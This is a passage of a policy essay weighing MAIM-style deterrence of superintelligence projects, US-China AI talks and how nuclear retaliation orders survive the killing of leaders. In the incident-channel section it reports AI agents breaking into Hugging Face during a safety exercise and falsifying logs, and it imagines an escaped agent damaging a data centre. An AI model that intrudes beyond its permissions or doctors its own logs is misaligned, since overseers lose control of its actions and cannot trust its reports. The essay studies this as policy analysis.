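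Sixty per cent seems high for this premise because of the six-month requirement. The model of strikes on compute described earlier suggests that destroying only the largest data centres would cause little delay, and its author considers a Chinese attack on the American programme almost infeasible. The steps China would be most willing to take are the least likely to delay the United States by six months. Delaney suggests that nuclear explosions high above the United States could set American AI back by years by damaging electronics and the power grid, but he ranks this as the least likely option. An American president would almost certainly treat it as a nuclear attack. Delaney points out that China might be readier to use force if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, but the attack would then be part of a war rather than a system of deterrence.

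### Whether the United States would back down

Most Americans would much rather avoid nuclear war than dominate the world through AI. The United States could also get most of what it wants in a world where China remains powerful, so Delaney thinks both countries would gain a great deal from a negotiated slowdown. China would have to accept limits too, because sabotaging American projects while racing ahead with its own would probably provoke escalation instead of a deal.

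Domestic politics could make it harder for the United States to back down. Opponents would call any concession under attack a surrender, although a president could say that the country was slowing down because of its own worries about safety. China has also issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so Washington might assume that it was bluffing. Starting with small attacks could correct this mistake, but it could also make Americans angrier and less willing to negotiate. Delaney's estimate depends heavily on which effect would be stronger.

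### Watching a rival's progress

A government that threatens to stop a rival's project at a certain point has to know when the project gets there. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. Developers themselves often cannot predict how good their next model will be, as Abecassis points out, and a finished model can improve a good deal when they find better ways to use it. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge all this from stolen documents and satellite photographs.

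Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects in any case, and a state that sees little may panic and attack. MAIM's inspections would reduce this danger. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice it.

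Abecassis argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand transparency from its rival, but the state needs that transparency to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but this would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

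Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is convincing only if states would attack one another's AI projects anyway. In that case, rules and inspections could prevent some mistakes. But if Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war over AI is unlikely, a government that announced it was ready to sabotage its rivals would add a danger that hardly existed before.

### Deciding what should trigger an attack

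Even a government with excellent intelligence would have to decide how much progress by a rival was too much. The rival could approach that limit in steps so small that none seemed worth a war, a tactic known as salami slicing. AI already helps people write code and design experiments, and its share of the work can rise a little with every new model, so there may never be a particular day when human researchers stop being necessary.

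Waiting for a full recursion would also leave little time to respond. Abecassis writes that some people think a recursion could produce a decisive advantage before other countries had identified it. He would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in large data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, but drawing the line there would require the world to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Rivals would also be threatening an existing industry, which demands much more of a country than asking it not to start something new.

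Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has suggested that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. They accept that a vague threshold like "AGI" would be useless, but think governments could make their warnings more precise over time by talking to each other. If talks failed, a first, limited act of sabotage would show the rival that it had gone too far. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which doesn't know exactly what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but is more careful than it would be if NATO countries never shot any down.

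These examples show that uncertainty can deter, but they all involve visible events. A country knows when its power goes out or a foreign drone crosses its border. With AI, the two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened, and the country under attack might believe it had done nothing unusual.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A threat to sabotage a nuclear power's most valuable industry could fail if that power threatens something worse in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might decide that living with American superintelligence is less dangerous than attacking it. Michael Mazarr later summarised a commentary he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, which began much of this debate, as arguing that neither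 country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Rehman and his co-authors also point out that a government has little incentive to stop under the threat of sabotage, because it loses the project whether it gives up or a rival destroys it. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and needs to spend another 5 to finish it. If sabotage would destroy only the project, the government should continue unless the sabotage has more than a 95 per cent chance of working. If successful sabotage also came with attacks on other targets that did 100 worth of damage, the government should give up once that chance rose above about 48 per cent.

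Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it works by making the project fail, and the second deterrence by punishment. Abecassis doubts that sabotage alone could guarantee failure, since developers can restart from saved copies and attacks rarely reach every machine. A state that relied on MAIM would then have to add punishment, which is much more likely to escalate. In tabletop exercises he has seen, where people play the governments and companies in an AI crisis, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, which slows both programmes. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development, though he admits that the sample is small.

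In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. Protecting its projects would take money that the country could otherwise spend on research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke sabotage, such as a recursion. If it ignored several rounds of escalation and refused to negotiate, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would race on regardless.

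The reply leaves MAIM with a smaller role. Slowing a rival and learning about its intentions can be worthwhile, but Hendrycks and colleagues had written that anyone seeking an AI monopoly must assume competitors will stop the project before it nears completion. If the rival expects only a delay, other governments will eventually have to decide whether to bomb the project or let it finish.

### Attacks that nobody admits to

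The mildest forms of sabotage are also the easiest to deny. Wildeford and Delaney see this as another way MAIM falls short of MAD, since a country cannot punish an attacker it can't identify. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not require identifying the attacker. If companies know that a recursion would probably attract sabotage, they have a reason to avoid one, whoever the saboteur is.

This is correct, but it is in tension with the escalation ladder. Early sabotage is meant to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a warning works only if the rival knows that someone sent it. Engineers may blame the damage on their own mistake or on the wrong country, so a Russian operation could lead to American retaliation against China. The attacker could privately admit the sabotage, but it would then lose the protection that made acting covertly attractive.

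Mueller argues that a state that expects to hide its role in sabotage is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation, although attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. He thinks being able to trace attacks is clearly worthwhile, whichever strategy a country follows.

### Hiding and rushing

A government that took MAIM seriously could respond by making its AI programme harder to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do this by moving data centres underground, spreading training across many sites, concealing its progress and promising massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM in which nobody has agreed on the rules.

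Threatening sabotage could also speed up the race it is meant to deter. A country that completed a superintelligence before its rivals acted might be able to prevent them from ever attacking it, so each side would have a reason to finish sooner and to strike earlier. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state would find it difficult to hide its AI projects. The largest data centres give off too much heat to be put underground easily, and protecting them would take a lot of time and effort that the country needs to stay competitive. Trying would also reveal the government's intentions, and its rivals could act before it had finished. They argue that a hidden, heavily protected race would be even more dangerous than the present one, which gives states a reason to keep their projects visible.

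Protecting data centres is a less reliable sign of hostile intentions than it was when MAIM was proposed. Since Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres, any company building in the Gulf has had an ordinary reason to want thicker walls or scattered sites. A rival could mistake these precautions for preparations to race to superintelligence. Under MAIM, governments would have to leave a very valuable industry exposed to everyone who might want to attack it, including countries and terrorists with no interest in preventing superintelligence.

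### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller instead asks how a country can persuade others not to attack its AI programme. The first of his three approaches is protection. A country can defend, hide or strengthen its data centres, or build enough spare capacity to make an attack pointless. It can also attack the rival's weapons before they are used, but this risks starting the war it wants to avoid. Protection is expensive, and a country must spend most of the money before it knows whether an attack will come. An attacker can also look for whatever the defender has left exposed. If an attack costs almost nothing, as some cyberattacks do, a rival may try it even with a small chance of success.

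The second approach is to threaten punishment. The United States already pays for armed forces that can fight China, so this may be cheaper than protecting everything. Threatening only to do the same damage in return might not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might willingly lose its own data centres to destroy better ones. Nuclear weapons probably deter large attacks on either country's AI industry, but some sabotage must be too minor to provoke a nuclear response, and neither side knows exactly where that threshold is.

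Mueller's third approach is reassurance, which means making peace more attractive to the rival. This could include joint research, more openness or access to the benefits of AI. He warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will believe actions before words, so a country racing hard for superintelligence will have trouble seeming harmless. Promises of restraint also face the commitment problem.

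A country would probably combine all three, but they can interfere with each other. Strong defences make it harder to reassure a rival by remaining vulnerable, and sharing technology may make the rival better at attacking. Mueller recommends starting with measures that cause few of these conflicts, such as reducing obvious weaknesses and looking for areas where both China and the United States want less risk. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. This may be difficult, because AI companies attract investors by saying how powerful their products will be.

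### Rideout and mutual restraint

RAND researchers have since developed two alternatives to MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the changes that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They propose making the AI industry resilient and countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. The plan is meant to leave the United States with good options whether AGI comes early or late and whoever builds it first, rather than to win or slow the race.

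Mazarr's proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. The two countries would also cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would watch China's progress closely and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into making society more resilient, through better cybersecurity, stronger infrastructure and preparations for recovering from disasters.

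Mazarr bases this on a forecast that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others, so neither country will face a single moment at which it is about to lose everything. He expects the more likely danger to be a series of serious incidents, such as a new pathogen or an attack on infrastructure. He accepts that his view of the risk would change if a clear threshold appeared and one country feared strategic defeat. Mutual promises would be weakest in that situation.

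Both proposals would have governments protect their AI industries, while MAIM would have them hold back. Nuclear strategists, who have dealt with a similar question, generally think that protecting a country's missiles is stabilising, because the country can then wait out a crisis without fear of losing them. Many think that shielding the whole country is destabilising, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack. If AGI would bring only moderate military advantages, as Fearon expects, a protected data centre is like a protected missile, and RAND's advice seems better. If superintelligence would let its owner disarm everyone else, protecting it during development would look to a rival like cover for a first strike.

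The choice also depends on how bad the possible outcomes would be. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by MAIM, a long joint slowdown, and an American race that China does not interrupt. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless development slows down might accept some risk of war to slow it down, while someone who thinks developers will solve the safety problems anyway would see little reason to take that risk. Delaney recommends a few measures that both could support, including research on verifying an agreement and making AI systems safe.

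### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

MAIM's defenders and critics agree that the American and Chinese governments should talk, but earlier attempts went badly. Officials from the two countries met in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. That November the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

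The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. The newspaper reports that the administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities that alarmed both governments. At a summit in Washington in late September, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the countries reached no formal agreement on AI itself.

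The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", is misleading. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that President Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The Chinese announcement calls it an AI dialogue. Neither government has said it will negotiate limits on superintelligence in the sense that worries Hendrycks and his critics.

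The incident channel is not yet working. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as a proposal.

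The governments also have to settle what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such events. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. VOA also cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

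A working channel could prevent one kind of mistaken retaliation. If an American AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese data centre, Washington could quickly explain that nobody had ordered it, though Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe Washington. The channel would do less about a race to superintelligence, since a country deliberately building a more powerful system has no accident to report. Neither government has publicly said what AI development by the other would lead it to use force. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows.

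## How orders to retaliate survive the loss of leaders

An attacker that feared nuclear retaliation for bombing a rival's data centres might also consider a decapitation strike. This would protect the attacker only if no order to retaliate reached any of the rival's surviving weapons. Nuclear states have worked since the 1950s on ways to get such an order through. Most public information about these methods concerns the United States and Britain.

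### From warning to launch

The American procedure is very fast and depends on one person. Bruce Blair, a nuclear missile launch officer in the 1970s who became one of the system's best-informed critics, describes it minute by minute in *Loose cannons* (2020). In his example, Russia fires long-range missiles that take nearly half an hour to arrive.

American satellites would detect the heat of the Russian rockets within a minute. By the fourth minute, warning crews must say how confident they are that an attack is under way. If their confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and whichever advisers they can reach. A duty officer briefs the president for about a minute. The president then has roughly six minutes to choose a response, while ground radars check what the satellites detected. Pentagon staff confirm the president's identity with a code from a card, then send a short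 launch order directly to the missile, submarine and bomber crews. The crews compare the codes in the order with codes they already hold. Land-based missiles would start to leave their silos about 22 minutes after the Russian launch.

Other officials can advise the president, but none has formal power to approve or block the order. An attack that killed the president and other senior leaders would disrupt some stages much more than others.

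| Stage | What the loss of leaders would interrupt | What bridges the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Very little, since sensors and their crews work without new orders | Satellites and radars report to several command centres at once |
| Assessment | Senior commanders might not be alive to judge whether the attack is real | Other headquarters receive the same data |
| Decision | Nobody with the authority to choose a response might be reachable | Successors, authority given in advance, sealed letters, or a decision made before the warheads land |
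| Authentication | A successor might have trouble proving his or her identity | Military command centres hold the codes that make an order valid |
| Transmission | The main command centre might no longer exist | Alternate command posts, aircraft and several kinds of radio |
| Launch | Crews might receive no order, or only part of one | Aircraft can launch land-based missiles, and British submarines carry everything they need to fire |

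The decision to retaliate is the hardest stage to back up. Engineers can build a second transmitter, but a government that wants a second decision-maker has to give someone else the power to use nuclear weapons.

### The always/never dilemma

Political leaders want nuclear weapons that will always work when they order an attack, even just after their country has suffered one. They also want nobody ever to use the weapons by accident or without permission. Many measures that help with one aim hinder the other, a problem that Feaver and Geers discuss in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* as the "always/never dilemma". Governments also want civilians to control nuclear weapons more tightly than other weapons, which makes the problem worse.

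Suppose a missile will not fire without a code that only the president has. This prevents a rogue officer from launching it, but it also prevents a loyal officer from retaliating if the president is dead. If the president gives the officer the code in advance, the missile can still be fired after a decapitation strike, but only the officer's obedience then prevents an unauthorised launch.

President Truman gave much more weight to preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons than to ensuring retaliation. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) recounts that he kept the bombs with a civilian agency because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. This was reasonable while the Soviet Union could not destroy Washington in half an hour. As Soviet forces grew, later presidents gave up some control to improve their chances of being able to retaliate.

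### Successors and spare command posts

If an American president dies, the vice president takes over, followed by the Speaker of the House, the senior senator who presides in the vice president's absence, and then the cabinet. Most of these people work in Washington, so one attack could kill nearly all of them. Feaver and Geers doubt that more than a handful of them would be ready to manage a nuclear war, because the plans are so secret and complicated.

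Rehearsals have gone badly. In February 1977 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, tested the plan for evacuating the government. The president's helicopter arrived late, and nobody could find most of the officials it was supposed to rescue. In a later exercise, several regional commanders failed to reach their secure telephones in time.

The Reagan administration tried to make succession more reliable by pairing cabinet members with experienced officials, often including a retired senior official. In a crisis, several of these teams would go to different secret locations, so that at least one possible president would probably survive with competent advisers. According to Edelman, Reagan approved the scheme in September 1982 in a directive that remains classified.

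Dispersing successors could leave two teams that cannot talk to each other both believing they are in charge. Feaver and Geers describe a similar risk of "multiple presidents" if command passed automatically to the defence secretary and then to senior officers. Someone might take over when a communications link failed and still be giving orders when it came back.

The United States also keeps spare command posts. From February 1961 to July 1990, the Air Force always had an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air, ready to take over if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. Today the Air Force keeps a converted Boeing 747 ready to take off within minutes as a command post for national leaders, and the Navy has aircraft that relay orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles themselves. Edelman thinks these aircraft are especially important because America's adversaries know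 where the backup command posts on the ground are.

The aircraft have weaknesses. Blair, a former support officer for Looking Glass, recalls that his unit nearly panicked when it learned that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions might make the plane impossible to steer within minutes. The military has since protected its command aircraft better, but it has few of them, and two of the Navy's had serious accidents in 2019.

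A spare command post is useful only if it can issue a valid order, so each new post increases the number of people who could wrongly issue an order. Blair knew of an exercise in which the headquarters of the nuclear forces retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

A president can also use pre-delegation, deciding before a war that commanders may use nuclear weapons if they cannot reach anyone with the authority to order their use. This is legally attractive because the commander carries out an order the president has already given, so nobody has to work out who the new president is. It also costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack.

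President Eisenhower adopted the idea in stages. In March 1956 the National Security Council approved a policy paper that provided for the president to authorise nuclear use in advance (*NSC 5602/1, “Basic National Security Policy”*, put online by Wellerstein, 2020). By the end of that year he had given commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons for air defence. American forces were about to get nuclear anti-aircraft weapons, which crews would have to fire almost as soon as they saw Soviet bombers. In May 1957 Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation that also covered retaliation.

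The detailed instructions took until the end of the decade to complete. According to Burr (2001), who published them, a commander could act if there was no time or no means to contact the president and the enemy had either attacked the United States with nuclear weapons or launched a major attack on large American forces abroad. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

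The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks from conventional ones. If Soviet tanks had suddenly overrun American troops in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war without asking Washington. Eisenhower had doubts about this, but it fit his strategy, which relied on using nuclear weapons early in any big European war.

To limit the risk, Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody would assume authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the document. But Blair writes that those commanders passed the authority down to a larger group of generals and admirals, including the officer on board Looking Glass.

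Orders written in advance may not fit the war that happens. Under a plan called Furtherance, American forces could in some circumstances launch a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that commanders could respond to only one of the two countries, and would answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The existing plan could have led the United States to destroy a country that had not attacked it.

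Pre-delegation also removes technical barriers to an unauthorised launch. Feaver and Geers explain that a commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order. A commander who broke the rules could therefore issue an illegal order that looked genuine, and Blair and his crewmate could not have told it from a legal one.

Some commanders interpreted their authority loosely. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft gathering for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. None of Eisenhower's conditions allowed such a strike.

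The government kept these arrangements secret for decades. The first documents proving they existed appeared in *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), published by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that gets government papers declassified. When Burr published the instructions three years later, the Pentagon was still withholding parts of them, apparently because those parts related to war plans still in use.

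It is unclear when, or whether, pre-delegation ended. Feaver and Geers mention reported plans to revoke at least some of it in 1976, but Blair writes that it continued under Reagan and that President Clinton quietly withdrew it in about 1993. He bases this on conversations with senior generals, and says that Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry, confirmed it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cites unnamed sources who said in 1998 that some elements still existed. Blair's evidence is stronger, since he names a person who would have known. But an attacker could not rely on the authority staying withdrawn, because a president could restore it in a crisis without telling anyone outside the chain of command.

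Something similar could happen during a war even without a standing policy. In *Right of Launch*, Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020) imagine a president who orders a small nuclear strike and then has to leave the White House. The president might also send out a code that unlocks all the remaining missiles, for fear of losing communications. Commanders and crews could then fire them without further permission. If the president later wanted to stop the war, replacing the codes would take about a day at a missile base and days or weeks for submarines at sea.

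### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain is small enough for one attack to destroy the government and most of its communications. It keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, one of which is always at sea. Only the prime minister can order a launch, but in a crisis he or she may name deputies to take over that decision if the prime minister is killed. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who was responsible for nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, explains these arrangements in *United Kingdom* (2019).

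If the deputies die too, the submarine's commander can open a letter. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters for the four submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* reports that each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. Before opening it, the commander must complete a long series of checks to establish that such an attack has probably happened.

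The government made the practice public in 2008 but has never revealed what any prime minister wrote. The Guardian once reported that the options included retaliating, going to Australia, joining the American forces if they still existed, and using the commander's own judgement. In July 2026 the Ministry of Defence said it held no documents showing whether these were the options (tompashby, 2026, *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*). The ministry also suggested that nobody keeps the old letters when a new prime minister replaces them, so historians will probably never know what they said.

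This secrecy helps deterrence. A prime minister who thinks it would be pointless to kill millions of people after Britain has been destroyed can write "do not retaliate" without reducing an enemy's fear of retaliation. The letter would lose much of its value if anyone leaked it.

The drawback is that British missiles have no code locks controlled from London. A submarine must be able to fire when nobody in Britain is alive to send a code, so its crew has all the information needed for a launch. Only strict procedures and the honesty of several people on board prevent an unauthorised one. The commander might also misjudge whether Britain has been destroyed, since a submarine that avoids transmitting can't simply radio home to check.

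### Launch on warning

A government can order retaliation before the enemy's warheads can kill its leaders. Under this policy, called launch on warning, it fires once satellites and radars detect an attack, while the president can still give the order and the land-based missiles are still intact. The United States became able to do this in the early 1970s, when its satellites could first detect a missile launch almost immediately. The Carter administration later added a version of launch on warning to the nuclear war plan.

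In 1979, William Odom, a White House military aide, wanted to cancel that option. In a memo released by the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that an attack on American missiles was under way. He also pointed out that the American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

False alarms support Odom's first argument. The State Department's Office of the Historian records two false warnings of a nuclear attack, in November 1979 and June 1980. Blair writes that in the two most frightening incidents, warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three, and were dismissed on the spot. Much earlier, a study for Eisenhower's National Security Council noted that the air force could recall bombers, but not missiles, after a false alarm.

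In 1981 President Reagan decided that the United States would not depend on launch on warning but would leave Soviet planners unsure whether it might use the option. Under guidance from 2013, which Blair says was still in force in 2020, the Pentagon was to reduce its reliance on launch on warning but keep it available. According to the National Security Archive, statements by Vladimir Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar policy.

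Launch on warning fails if the warning comes too late. A missile from a submarine might arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves little time to decide. A low-flying cruise missile from a submarine near the coast might explode before anyone detected it. Launch on warning therefore protects silos deep inland better than it protects a leader in a capital near the sea.

It would also make a raid on data centres more dangerous. Some modern missiles can change direction in flight, so warning crews may not know where the missiles are going, and no sensor can reliably detect whether an approaching missile has a nuclear warhead. A president with six minutes to decide might mistake a conventional attack on a computing site for the start of a decapitation strike.

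### Five routes for one order

A country with several ways to send an order is much harder to silence than one with a single good transmitter. Suppose it has five, and an attacker can cut each of them with a probability of 90 per cent. If success against one route makes no difference to the others, the probability of cutting all five is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

so at least one route survives about 41 per cent of the time. With ten routes, the figure would be 65 per cent.

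In the simple model of preventive war described earlier, a 4 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation was enough to make an attack irrational, unless leaders feared something worse than losing the dispute. To get the risk below 4 per cent here, the attacker would need a more than 99 per cent chance of cutting each of the five routes.

The calculation assumes that the routes fail independently, but real routes often don't. Several may depend on the same satellites or software, or be vulnerable to the same electromagnetic pulse. In the extreme case, all five routes fail together or not at all, so an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of cutting any one route also has a 90 per cent chance of cutting all five, rather than 59 per cent.

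A less extreme case is probably more realistic. Suppose there is an even chance that the attacker has found a flaw that disables every route, and that otherwise it has an independent 80 per cent chance of cutting each one. Its chance of cutting any particular route is again 90 per cent, but its chance of cutting all five is 66 per cent. Adding more routes of the same kind could not reduce that chance below 50 per cent, because the flaw would disable them all.

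Backup transmitters also share a weakness, because they are all useless if nobody alive has the authority to send an order. Pre-delegation and the British letters remove this weakness, but extra radios cannot.

An attacker would have great difficulty finding out which of these cases it faced. Even the owners of a command system know little about how it would perform in a war. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an instruction from the command that runs America's nuclear forces. The command measures how often crews receive a valid order and carry it out correctly, but leaves this rate out when it calculates the chance that a weapon will reach its target. Hayes concludes that the overall probability of an order leading to a successful strike is unknown, and the test results are classified.

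General John Hyten, who then led the command, told Congress in 2019 that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months. He added that he could not really explain why the system worked so well, because engineers had built it 50 years earlier out of many different pathways. Hayes worries that good results in peacetime could make American commanders overconfident about a nuclear war.

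A foreign planner would have to estimate from outside whether a rival's orders to retaliate would survive the loss of its leaders. Spies might find a weakness, but testing it on the real network would risk discovery, and the rival would then repair it. The attacker also couldn't test how people would behave, such as what a British prime minister had written or whether an American general with no orders would fire. It would learn whether its estimate was right only after starting the war.

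### The case that decapitation could work

Edelman, a former under secretary of defence, gives the most serious recent argument for worrying about decapitation. He calls decapitation "the only plausible theory of victory in nuclear war", because a country cannot hope to win a nuclear exchange with an enemy that keeps firing back. He wants the United States to modernise its command system before Russia or China is tempted to attack it.

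His best historical evidence is a 1961 Pentagon study, which found that 35 Soviet missiles aimed at 14 sites would have at least a 90 per cent chance of destroying the whole top level of political and military command over America's strategic nuclear forces. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded that the command system was highly vulnerable at almost every link. The United States already had hundreds of bombers, but an attacker with a fairly small number of weapons might have prevented it from using them.

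An attack on a country's leadership looks more promising when one person holds the authority to retaliate. That leader's death might leave subordinates unsure who was in charge, whether an order was genuine, or even which country had attacked them. Officers trained never to fire without a valid order might wait for one that nobody could send. If the attack came from a nearby submarine, subordinates would have to sort out the confusion only after the explosions.

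Blair also thought that the American command system would probably collapse within minutes or at most hours of a first strike, even though submarines could keep their missiles safe for months. Edelman adds that Russia may be developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and that China tested a hypersonic weapon in 2021 that can approach from an unexpected direction. The United States depends on some very old equipment, and recently stopped using floppy disks from the 1970s to send launch orders.

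These are good reasons for an American president to worry, but they would not make an attacker confident. The 1961 study estimated the chance of killing the top commanders, not the chance of preventing retaliation. Eisenhower's advance orders were still in force, and some of the officers who held them were far from Washington. The United States soon kept a command post in the air at all times, which removed much of the weakness the study had found.

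Even if the system collapsed within hours, as Blair forecast, an attacker could still face retaliation. An order takes only a few minutes to send, and a submarine that received it could fire after the rest of the system had failed. Officials might also act without waiting for the president. In October 1973 Henry Kissinger and a few colleagues raised the alert level of American forces worldwide while President Nixon slept. Raising an alert is much less serious than ordering a launch, but the episode shows that senior officials can take over quickly when they think the country is in danger.

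Killing the rival's leaders would create another problem for a government that only wanted to stop an AI project. Nobody would be left to agree to a ceasefire or order a submarine crew to stand down, so there might be no one able to keep the war limited.

### The most exposed states

A state is most exposed if it is small, close to its enemies, and dependent on one leader and a few command posts. It is less exposed if it keeps submarines at sea and has authorised someone to use them after the leadership is gone. North Korea is probably the most exposed. Its territory is small, power belongs to one man, and American and South Korean forces are very close. This helps explain why its law provides for automatic retaliation if an attack endangers its command system.

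Pakistan and Israel are also within a few minutes' missile flight of possible enemies, although many experts think that Israel has nuclear weapons on submarines. Britain would lose its government more easily than a larger country would, but its letters of last resort are meant for that situation. Russia has a huge territory, deep command bunkers and a partly automatic system called Perimeter.

The United States and China matter most in a conflict over AI. Washington is near the coast, so a submarine could threaten the president with very little warning, but the country has many people who could take over and many places they could command from. China has invested in deep underground command posts. Much less is publicly known about who could order retaliation if China's top leaders were dead, so it is hard for American planners to judge whether a decapitation strike would work.

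China might be safer if it revealed a little more about any advance orders it has given to retaliate. Feaver and Geers point out that a government has to decide how much to publish about such orders, because some knowledge of them deters an attack, while too much helps an enemy to defeat them. Britain announces that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret. If Chinese officers already have secret instructions to retaliate when their leaders can't give the order, an American president who has never heard of them could wrongly conclude that killing those leaders would prevent a nuclear reply.

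## What happened in wars where leaders were targeted

No state has killed the leaders of a nuclear power to stop it from retaliating, so the closest evidence of what subordinates do after such an attack comes from conventional wars. The fullest case is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. They killed Iran's supreme leader at the start, and Iran had spent nearly 20 years preparing to fight without its top commanders.

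### The first day of the war in Iran

The attack began at 8:15 a.m. Israeli time, according to Alma Research and Education Center's *Daily Report* (2026). American intelligence had learned that Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, would meet senior officials in Tehran that morning. He had a bunker about 30 metres underground, but Israeli officials said he was above ground shortly before the strike. AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) places his death in the first hour.

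Strikes that day also killed Mohammad Pakpour, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's missile campaign. The armed forces chief, the defence minister and the head of the supreme leader's military office died too. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) cited a CBS report that at least 40 leaders had died, and wrote that evening that it was unclear who was ruling Iran.

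Iran fired back after about two hours. It launched its first salvo at Israel at 10:10 Israeli time, according to Massa (2026), *Iran responds to USA and Israel with ballistic missile launches*. Iran then fired missiles and drones towards American bases in seven countries, from Jordan to the United Arab Emirates.

The size of this first response is less certain. The Institute for the Study of War relayed an Israeli correspondent's figure of 170 ballistic missiles, while Cicurel (2026), in *Iran's Missile Firepower Has Almost Run Out*, counts 428. Cicurel works for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which favours close military ties with Israel. The totals through the fourth day also differ. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones, while Cicurel's daily figures add up to 892 missiles. American commanders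 said the first day's attacks caused no American casualties and no meaningful damage to the bases they were using against Iran.

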